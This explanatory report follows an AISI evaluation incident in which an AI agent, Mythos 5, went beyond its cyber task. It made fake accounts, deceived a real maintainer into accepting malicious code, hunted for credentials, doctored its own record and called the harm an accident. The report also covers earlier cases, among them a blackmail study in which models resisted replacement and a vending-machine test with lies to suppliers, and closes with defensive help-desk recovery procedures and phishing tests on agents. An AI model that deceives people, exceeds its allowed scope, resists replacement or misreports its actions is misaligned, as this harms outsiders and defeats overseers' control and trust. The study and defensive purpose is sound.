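Mythos 5 continued after the warning. It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, said the malicious part was an accident and considered returning under a new identity. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it stopped only when the run reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

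AISI discovered the incident on the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' actions in real time, and it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its investigation found no real-world harm.

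### Why an agent with a technical task deceived people

AISI attributes the deception mainly to persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, some of which involved deceiving people. On this account, the agent needed no hostile motive and no interest in the maintainer beyond the approval the maintainer could give.

According to SC Media, some agents on the new network received instructions written for the older, easier one. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that these instructions wrongly put the intended route to the flag off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went outside the test even with correct instructions.

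AISI also points out that it never explicitly told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. Until then, it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. An explicit ban might not have been enough. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten runs with faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the network it had been told to leave alone. But obeying that rule meant almost certain failure, and an agent may be more likely to obey a ban when it has another way to finish the task.

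Open internet access and disabled filters explain how the agent could reach real people, but not why it lied to them. Some critics, though, think the set-up explains nearly everything. Willison wrote that, under these two conditions, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In the magazine's *AI agents went rogue again*, she also warned that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible.

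These critics are right that AISI took a foreseeable risk, but the set-up probably doesn't fully explain the deception. The six other models went outside the test in only one of 79 runs, by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says neither of the model's two actions in that run involved social engineering, according to CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. The set-up made the deception possible, but something about Mythos 5 made it much more likely. Greater ability may be part of the reason, since a weaker model might give up before creating a false identity.

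Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, which suggests that it is hard to train away. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, put more weight on the lack of live monitoring. Monitoring could have stopped the agent early, but it wouldn't have made it less inclined to lie.

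### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

The agent may have believed that it was deceiving a character in an exercise. In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the test, according to AISI's early analysis.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). A model can process only so much text at once, so during a long task, software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another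 program imitating the internet so that the model could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The instruction cut the rate from every observed run to 12%, which is still high for such a plain order.

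False belief can't fully explain the deception, because the model could reach the right conclusion when asked but didn't act on it while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. An agent's good answers about deception are therefore not reliable evidence of how it will treat the staff it meets during a task.

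The researchers describe the behaviour as "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favoured conclusions that let it carry on. For example, the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

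That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was human, so there were bound to be more bad arguments for the claim that they weren't. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, which a lack of ability can't explain.

Often the agents didn't consider whether the people involved were real. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A maintainer receives the same false message whether the agent wrongly decided that the maintainer was fictional or never thought about it.

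### The same behaviour in simulated tests

To test whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios, with simulated people and systems, in which an agent had a cybersecurity task and could attack outsiders, such as software maintainers, to complete it. Nobody asked the agents to deceive anyone. The researchers recorded several stages of unsanctioned behaviour, including creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer. The final stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often each model reached that stage and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they held back.

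| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
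| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The second column can be falsely reassuring without the third. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it predicted the attack would fail. If an attack became easier or the model more capable, it could start attempting delivery without becoming any more willing to harm outsiders.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. An agent that believes no real person is involved may behave differently from one dealing with a real maintainer. The attacks still count against the model because they broke the rules of its task.

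Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and tests that models recognise can't distinguish between them.

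In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%, but it used different scenarios and a narrower definition of failure, so the two results don't contradict each other. The large gap shows how much the result depends on the test, and neither figure predicts how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use.

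### Responses from the developers and METR

In its first response, in August, Anthropic told CRN that it couldn't confirm the technical details, and pointed out that AISI had used the open internet and a version of the model without the standard safeguards. OpenAI likewise told Scientific American that the test conditions didn't reflect ordinary use.

By October, Anthropic had studied the records and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", Constantin reports. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in these tests.

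AISI now requires its researchers to justify internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also began scanning about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour, according to The Record. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, and eWeek reports that it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's pre-release testing. Pausing unsafe tests is reasonable, but an outside evaluator discovered this deception, and running fewer outside tests would make similar cases easier to miss.

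AISI promised an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. When AISI published its own investigation, it said it was sharing the records and relevant access with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its review, so the detailed accounts still come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model. Both have been open about their failures, but they chose what to measure.

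METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic covering four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agents in those tests had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. AISI did not tell its agents this. According to The Record, AISI also says its case differs because the agent relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI were technical break-ins.

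### Earlier cases of unrequested deception

The best-known earlier case dates from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the model got a hired worker to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model gave a false reason for needing help.

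GPT-4 lied to a real worker without being told to. Researchers had suggested the hiring service and carried out the steps on the web for the model. The case shows that a model would lie to keep a task going, but not that it could have planned and run the deception alone.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. The model could read that an executive, also fictional, planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Nobody had told it to, but the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent its replacement. The study concerns threats more than lies, though both are forms of social engineering.

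The two studies found that suspicion of a test can have opposite effects. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Mythos 5, however, justified going ahead on the grounds that its target was simulated. Evaluators therefore have to find out which kind of test a model believes it is in, because it may behave better if it treats the test as an examination of its conduct but may continue an attack if it treats the target as practice.

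Developers now publish similar findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses a test by Andon Labs in which the model ran a simulated vending-machine business. The model lied to suppliers and told a customer that it had sent a refund when it hadn't. It had not been told to lie, but it had been urged to make as much money as it could. Such tests can reveal a model's willingness to deceive, but they can't show whether real suppliers would have believed its lies.

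Also in February 2026, an agent published an article accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, had rejected the agent's code because the project wanted people to do that kind of task. He said the article presented invented details as fact. The anonymous person who ran the agent later denied having told it to write the article. Outsiders can't check this, so the agent may not have acted entirely on its own.

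| Case | Person deceived or pressed | Was the person real? | Did anyone request it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 test, 2023 | Hired worker | Yes | No, but researchers suggested hiring help |
| Blackmail study, 2025 | Company executive | No | No, but the scenario left few alternatives |
| Vending-machine test, 2026 | Suppliers and a customer | No | No, but the instructions stressed profit |
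| matplotlib, February 2026 | Software maintainer | Yes | The agent's owner says no |
| AISI incident, July 2026 | Software maintainer | Yes | No |
| AISI's 100 scenarios, 2026 | Maintainers and other outsiders | No | No |

Unlike the experiments with phishing emails and telephone calls, these cases are evidence of when AI deceives people without being told to. But they became known because they were alarming, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count includes much besides lying to people.

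### An approval and a password

The agent in the July incident was mainly trying to get the maintainer to approve a piece of code. It didn't need to log in as the maintainer, because the maintainer's approval would have been enough. Such approvals deserve as much protection as passwords, since accepted code can reach everyone who installs the project.

The failure of the July attempt is weak evidence that a help desk would have resisted the same agent. The code under review was public, so a stranger could examine it and warn others, and the maintainer could reject it whoever had written it. A help-desk worker who receives a password reset request has nothing comparable to inspect, and nobody outside the conversation can see the request.

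Mythos 5 also looked for credentials. SC Media reports that some of its emails were attempts to infect the developers' computers and obtain GitHub credentials, so that it could approve the code itself. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, when a GitHub user, apparently Demir, tested malicious code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained control there and looked for GitHub credentials but found none. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, the agent repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and that an agent also tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. In most of these cases, the agent tried to take credentials from machines, as did the agent at Anthropic that searched a computer for other access tokens after failing to log in.

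An agent came closest to asking an operator for access after GitHub suspended its account. SC Media reports that it appealed to have the account restored, which is a form of account recovery. However, the agent had created the account itself, and there is no report that the appeal succeeded.

None of these cases shows an AI agent obtaining a credential from an operator without being told to deceive. The GPT-4 test comes closest, because a website may require a solved CAPTCHA before letting a visitor continue. But a solved CAPTCHA shows only that a human is present, and the worker in that test had no authority over the website.

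The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because nobody has published a search designed to find one. Anthropic's largest scan covered roughly 481 million records from its tests, training and other internal work, and found no further incidents as serious as the four the company had disclosed. But the scan's first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. An agent that misled a colleague over a company's internal chat to get a permission might leave no such sign.

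## Procedures that do not rely on spotting a deception

An honest employee and a perfect imitation of that employee sound the same on the telephone, so a help desk that decides on the conversation alone has to let both in or turn both away. Under a sound procedure, the worker starts the same checks for every caller, whether that is an honest employee, a practised criminal, a cloned voice or an AI agent that has invented an identity to finish its task. The outcome depends on things an impostor doesn't have or can't reach.

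Suppose again that one reset request in 10,000 comes from an impostor. If the impostor sounds exactly like the employee, a longer conversation doesn't change those odds. Now suppose the desk adds a check that 95% of genuine employees pass and only 1% of impostors do. Only about one in 950,000 callers who pass is an impostor, even though the worker is no better at judging people.

### Callbacks, managers and documents

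Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester did not choose. The simplest form is a callback, in which the worker hangs up and dials the number the company already has on file, because a number offered by the caller would not verify the request. If someone answers and confirms the request, the worker knows that whoever controls that phone supports it.

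Callbacks fail when somebody else controls the number, either because a carrier has moved it to an impostor's SIM card or because the help desk has put the impostor's number on file. The desk can guard against false entries by treating a change of number as strictly as a password reset, and by not relying on numbers that changed in, say, the past month. At five minutes each, callbacks for 10,000 resets a year would take about 833 hours and cost $25,000 at $30 an hour. Callbacks also don't work for employees who have lost their phones.

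A manager can confirm a request if they have an independent way of knowing it is real. Asking for the manager's name, as Clorox's fallback procedure reportedly did, is not enough. The help desk should find the manager in the company directory and ask them to contact the employee. Otherwise, the impostor could call the manager and deceive them instead of the help desk worker. Managers may also approve requests out of habit, as many users do with prompts from AI agents. The check takes two people's time, and at night the manager may not answer.

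In an in-person check, the employee brings an identity document to an office, where someone compares it with the employee's face and the company's records. This stops AI agents and criminals abroad, and anyone who turns up risks arrest. But it establishes only that the visitor is the person the company originally enrolled. A North Korean worker hired under a false identity could pass, because the company's records describe the impostor. Forged documents and careless inspection can also defeat the check, and a remote employee may have to spend a day travelling. A video check avoids the travel but removes much of the protection, because the impostor can be anywhere and can use software to alter their face.

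### NIST's rules for account recovery

Temoshok and colleagues describe account recovery as the weak point of many login systems, partly because the cost of call centres leads organisations to choose cheap, less secure backup methods. They warn that social engineering becomes a risk wherever a person assists. Their rules, written for US government systems, are part of the guidelines that NIST (2025) finalised in July 2025, the first major revision since 2017.

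To make account recovery rare, NIST recommends that organisations encourage each user to keep at least two ways of logging in, such as one security key on a keyring and another in a drawer. A user who loses one can log in with the other and register a replacement, without anyone having to judge who they are. For users who have lost too much to log in normally, NIST recognises four recovery methods.

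| Recovery method | What the user needs | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved recovery code | A code from the organisation that the user has kept offline, for example on paper | At least 64 random bits; works only once |
| Issued recovery code | A code that the organisation sends to an address it has already verified | At least six digits; expires after 10 minutes by text or voice, or 24 hours by email |
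| Recovery contact | A code that the organisation sends to a trusted person whom the user named in advance | Same as for issued codes, with up to 24 extra hours to pass the code on |
| Repeated identity proofing | Evidence of identity, as at enrolment | The evidence has to match the existing account |

Six digits can be enough if the system limits wrong guesses. If it allows no more than 100, someone guessing at random has at most one chance in 10,000 of succeeding.

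To recover an account with two-factor login, the user needs two codes from different methods, one code and a remaining login method such as a password, or a repeat of the identity check. For example, an employee could use a printed code and one sent to a verified email address. Neither code depends on how the employee sounds. However, NIST also lets organizations use staff for recovery instead, which leaves room for much weaker checks.

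At the highest of NIST's three login levels, the user needs a phishing-resistant key that can't leave its device. Yet most accounts at this level have the same recovery rules as ordinary two-factor accounts, so a password and a code sent by text message can be enough to replace the key. An impostor can persuade an employee to read out both. A stricter rule applies only if the organisation originally checked the user's identity in a supervised, on-site session. During recovery, it then has to compare the user's face, fingerprint or other biometric feature with the sample it collected in that session. Organisations would do well to apply the stricter rule to all their administrators, because an impostor may otherwise be able to get around a security key by reporting it lost.

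### Waiting periods and notices

NIST's rules require an organisation to notify the account holder of every account recovery and explain what to do if they didn't request it. The organisation must support at least two notification addresses and send the notice to all of them, though it needs to send postal letters only in certain cases, such as recovery at the highest level. Using several addresses is safer because an impostor may already be reading the employee's email.

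A notice alerts the one person who knows for certain whether the request is genuine, though it does not verify the caller. It can prevent a theft only if that person reads it before the new credential works. If it arrives just as the credential starts working, it may only shorten the time an intruder has access. Temoshok and colleagues mention that recovery may involve long waits, but they set no minimum.

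Suppose half of account holders read a notice within an hour and 95% within a day. A one-hour wait would then stop half of the impostors who got past the other checks, and a one-day wait would stop 95%. But if a company made all 10,000 genuine callers wait a day, it would lose 10,000 working days, roughly what 45 people work in a year. If it delayed only 200 requests from administrators and other powerful users, it would lose at most 200 days, and fewer if those users could use email in the meantime.

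Waiting doesn't help if the account holder is on a long flight, the addresses on file are out of date, or the company sends so many notices that employees stop reading them.

### Limits on staff and protection when they refuse

Temoshok and colleagues warn that one kind of login proof must never be enough to obtain another. For example, a password alone shouldn't let a user get a new list of recovery codes. A help desk can apply the same idea to its staff by letting one worker reset a password but requiring a different worker to replace the second factor. The software should enforce this limit so that a worker under pressure cannot bypass it.

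This limit prevents one mistake, or one bribed worker, from being enough to hand over an account, but it doesn't identify the caller. It fails if the second worker trusts the first without checking, just as a quorum fails when every signer reads the same false page. It also requires two people on duty. A small company that may not have two at night could let one worker handle ordinary accounts and make administrators wait until the morning.

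Any of these rules can fail if a senior caller can demand an exception. Executives and senior engineers often have the most access, so a mistaken exception for one of them would do the most harm. A company can spare workers from having to defend a refusal by stating in writing that nobody, including the chief executive, may waive a check, and that no worker will be disciplined for a refusal that follows the procedure.

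McWalters recommends that companies drop call-length targets for calls that involve someone's identity, and reward staff for following the verification procedure. Google Cloud, which published this advice, sells security services, but a company can follow it without buying anything. The main drawbacks are longer calls and some irritated executives. The benefit is uncertain, since claimed authority had no significant effect in the experiment with office keys. The protection also fails if a manager who publicly praises the rule privately complains about the next delay.

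### How security keys performed in a real attack

In August 2022, Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, disclosed that attackers had broken in through phishing. Around the same time, employees of the internet services company Cloudflare received text messages that linked to a copy of their login page. According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 employees received one within a minute on July 20, and three entered their passwords.

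Cloudflare trains all its employees to report suspicious messages, and the first reports arrived about a minute after the attack began. The attackers still obtained three working passwords, but their attempts to log in failed because every employee also needs a FIDO2 security key, which protects the account whether or not the employee recognises the fake page.

The security team warned all staff after nine minutes and reset the three passwords after 48 minutes. At a company that relied on one-time codes, the attackers could have logged in well before then. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees because it wants people to report mistakes quickly.

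The comparison with Twilio is not a controlled experiment, because the two companies differed in other ways and Cloudflare also used software to block the fake site. Cloudflare's account also promotes its own products. But its login records are direct evidence that the keys worked, because the attackers had correct passwords and still could not log in. Cloudflare also reported that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attack on its staff since it introduced the keys.

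The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant MFA for every service where it is possible, which they say withstands push bombing and the theft of phone numbers. They also advise companies to train staff against voice phishing, investigate logins that look risky, and keep testing their defences against the group's known methods. But their list contains no rule for verifying help desk callers, so a company could follow all of it and still let a worker replace a security key after one phone call.

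According to the same advisory, Scattered Spider originally broke in using broad phishing by email and text message, but later moved to more targeted approaches, including calls to help desks. The agencies don't attribute the change to security keys, but a company that strengthens its login should still expect more attempts on its recovery process.

### A lost phone at two in the morning

At 2 a.m., a caller gives the help desk a senior engineer's name and says they have lost the phone they use for MFA. They want a new one registered immediately because a payment system is failing. The engineer can change the company's production servers, so a wrong decision could do great damage. The caller sounds right and knows the system well, but the help desk worker doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or knowledge.

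The worker first alerts the backup engineer on the rota, who has working credentials and can start the repair. Refusing the caller then no longer prolongs the outage, and the desk can take as long as it needs to verify the caller's identity.

The worker also helps the caller report the phone lost so the system stops accepting it. NIST advises organisations to assume that someone else has the lost device and to disable it promptly. A user needs only one proof of identity, such as the password, to report the loss, because leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than blocking a good one by mistake. Removing access can be much easier than restoring it. The worker can't verify the caller by calling the phone back, because whoever has it would answer.

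| Check | What it establishes | If the caller is the engineer | If the caller is a perfect imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report the loss, using the password | The caller knows the password | The desk disables the lost phone | At worst, the engineer is locked out for the night |
| Log in with the password and a spare security key | The caller holds a key registered to the engineer | The engineer logs in and registers a new phone | The caller has no key |
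| Enter the password and a printed recovery code | The caller holds a code issued to the engineer | The engineer registers a new device | The caller has no code |
| Enter the password and a code sent to a recovery contact | A person the engineer chose has passed on the code | The engineer gets the code from the contact | The contact checks with the engineer and alerts the desk |
| Visit an office in the morning with identification | The visitor matches the company's records | The engineer receives a new key | The caller has to appear in person |

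The caller tries the checks in order until one succeeds. An engineer with a spare key is back at work within minutes. If none succeeds, the caller gets no access that night, however honest they seem.

The recovery contact is the weakest of these checks. A partner in the same house can see who is asking, but a friend who hears what sounds like the engineer's voice on the phone can't be sure who is calling, just as the help desk can't. The printed code also gives much less protection if the engineer keeps a copy on a laptop, where malicious software or an AI agent searching for a way to finish its task might find it.

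If the engineer gets in with a recovery code, the system sends notices to all their other addresses. For the rest of the night, the company limits the account to email, chat and reading system logs. The engineer can advise the backup engineer, who makes any changes to the servers. The engineer regains full access after visiting an office, or after a day if nobody objects to the notices.

Preparation largely determines how many honest engineers get stuck. As an invented example, suppose 70% have a spare key within reach, 60% of the rest can find their printed code, and 80% of those still locked out can reach their recovery contact. The remaining 2.4% have to wait for an office to open, which is about one engineer a year if the company receives 50 such calls annually. If nobody had a spare key or a printed code, 20% would have to wait, or ten a year. Giving each engineer a second key is a cheap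 way to make a strict procedure bearable.

### When an AI system handles recovery

Replacing help desk staff with AI agents may not solve the problem, even though an agent doesn't get tired at night or worry about annoying an executive. Meta used an AI support chatbot for Instagram account recovery, and hackers exploited it from April 17, 2026. The system sent password reset links to email addresses that weren't on file for the accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people, although SecurityWeek describes them as only potentially affected. According to Gizmodo, Meta discovered the breach on May 31, more than six weeks after it began.

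In its notice, Meta blamed a separate piece of code for failing to compare the addresses and maintained that the AI tool itself had worked as intended. If so, the case doesn't show that a chatbot is easier to deceive than a person. But neither should have been able to send those links. NIST's requirement to verify recovery addresses in advance would have blocked the links whatever the hackers wrote. Whittaker reports that two-factor authentication also protected the accounts that had it.

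If all 20,225 accounts were compromised, the hackers took over about 460 a day on average. That would probably be harder through a human help desk, where a careless worker makes mistakes one call at a time. A missing check in an automated system affects every request until somebody finds it. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the faulty code.

### Tests of AI agents as targets

Several security companies have tested whether an agent that holds credentials will give them to an impostor. Most of the agents were office assistants, not help desk workers, but they could hand over access in a similar way. AI developers have since released more capable models, which may do better.

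*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) reports the results of 30 simulated office tasks. The agents could read email, open web pages and take passwords from a vault, and each task contained a trap that the user hadn't mentioned. Eight models attempted every task three times, and their average safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. When they repeated the tasks with 1,200 words of general security guidance, the scores rose to between 95% and 99%.

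Critical failures, such as leaking a password or sending money to a criminal, fell from 287 to 10. (The article's introduction gives different totals, 65 and 2, for six models.) With the guidance, the models made one critical failure for every 72 attempts. At that rate, an agent would have about a 75% chance of at least one critical failure in 100 such tasks. Four of the models made none, but each made only 90 attempts, so their true failure rate could still be about 3%.

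1Password, which sells a password manager, wrote both the test and the guidance. The guidance mentions none of the 30 tasks, but Meller credits one of its rules with solving a task that every model had failed by forwarding meeting notes without noticing that they contained database passwords. The company probably knew which mistakes its guidance had to correct, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks written by someone else.

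The highest-scoring model without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6, typed the user's real password into a fake login page and only then warned that the page looked like phishing. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a similar case at Okta, in which an agent revealed a token for an email account and then advised the user to cancel the token. Such warnings help with cleanup but come too late to prevent the theft.

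Instructions helped less in Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). Varonis, which sells data security products, connected an agent to an inbox full of invented company data and tried four deceptions on two AI models. According to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*, one set of instructions covered ordinary office work, and a stricter set was explicitly aimed at detecting phishing.

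| What the agent received | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A request for system credentials in a team leader's name | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
| A request for customer data from a supposed colleague | Sent data on 247 customers | Sent data on 247 customers |
| A link to a fake gift card page | Entered invented details, then recognised the page | Blocked it immediately |
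| A consent request from a malicious application | Stopped before consenting | Stopped before consenting |

The strict instructions told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests, and the request for credentials came from an address outside the company. The agent had the information it needed but didn't use it. Varonis concludes that agents are worse than people at judging social situations, but it tested no people, and many employees comply with false requests too. It also doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

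*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured the effect of instructions on a much larger scale. A system prompt is the standing text that tells a model how to behave in a particular product. Litvak had 11 models judge 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another. The table gives the averages across all 11 models for the six general prompts.

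| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing emails missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Given 1,000 legitimate emails and ten phishing emails, the security-first prompt would let through about one phishing email and block 570 legitimate emails. A help desk agent that turned away more than half of genuine employees would be just as useless, and an employer would soon tell it to be more helpful.

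Litvak then tried more specific prompts that told the models to check whether an email's links matched its sender. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the links matched the sender in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, which made the rule look better than it would in many real offices. When Litvak added 100 legitimate emails whose links led elsewhere, as they often do when colleagues share documents, the model blocked 72 of them.

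The rule also failed when attackers controlled the feature it relied on. GPT-4o-mini caught only about 30% of 73 such phishing emails. Some models that had done well under general instructions did worse under the specific ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from catching 94.6% of phishing to 75.4%. The emails were synthetic and Litvak left out the most powerful models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the failure resembles that of security questions, because an impostor can supply any evidence that a fixed rule takes from the message itself. Litvak recommends giving models outside information, such as how long a web domain has existed.

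Kirk and Daly argue for limiting what an agent can reach, because it can't reveal a secret it never received. In their tests, agents sometimes refused to disclose credentials and sometimes gave them away. One agent, running on a model without the usual safeguards, entered its entire store of credentials into an ordinary web form. Okta sells products for controlling agents' access and gives no failure rates, but the argument for limiting access doesn't depend on a particular rate.

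A help desk could have an agent answer calls, explain the procedure and collect reports of lost phones, as long as the agent had no permission to change accounts. Software with fixed rules would check the recovery codes and send links only to verified addresses. Varonis also recommends that a person approve the most powerful actions. That person should check the request independently, for instance by calling the number on file, because an approver who reads only the agent's summary can't tell whether an impostor has deceived the agent.
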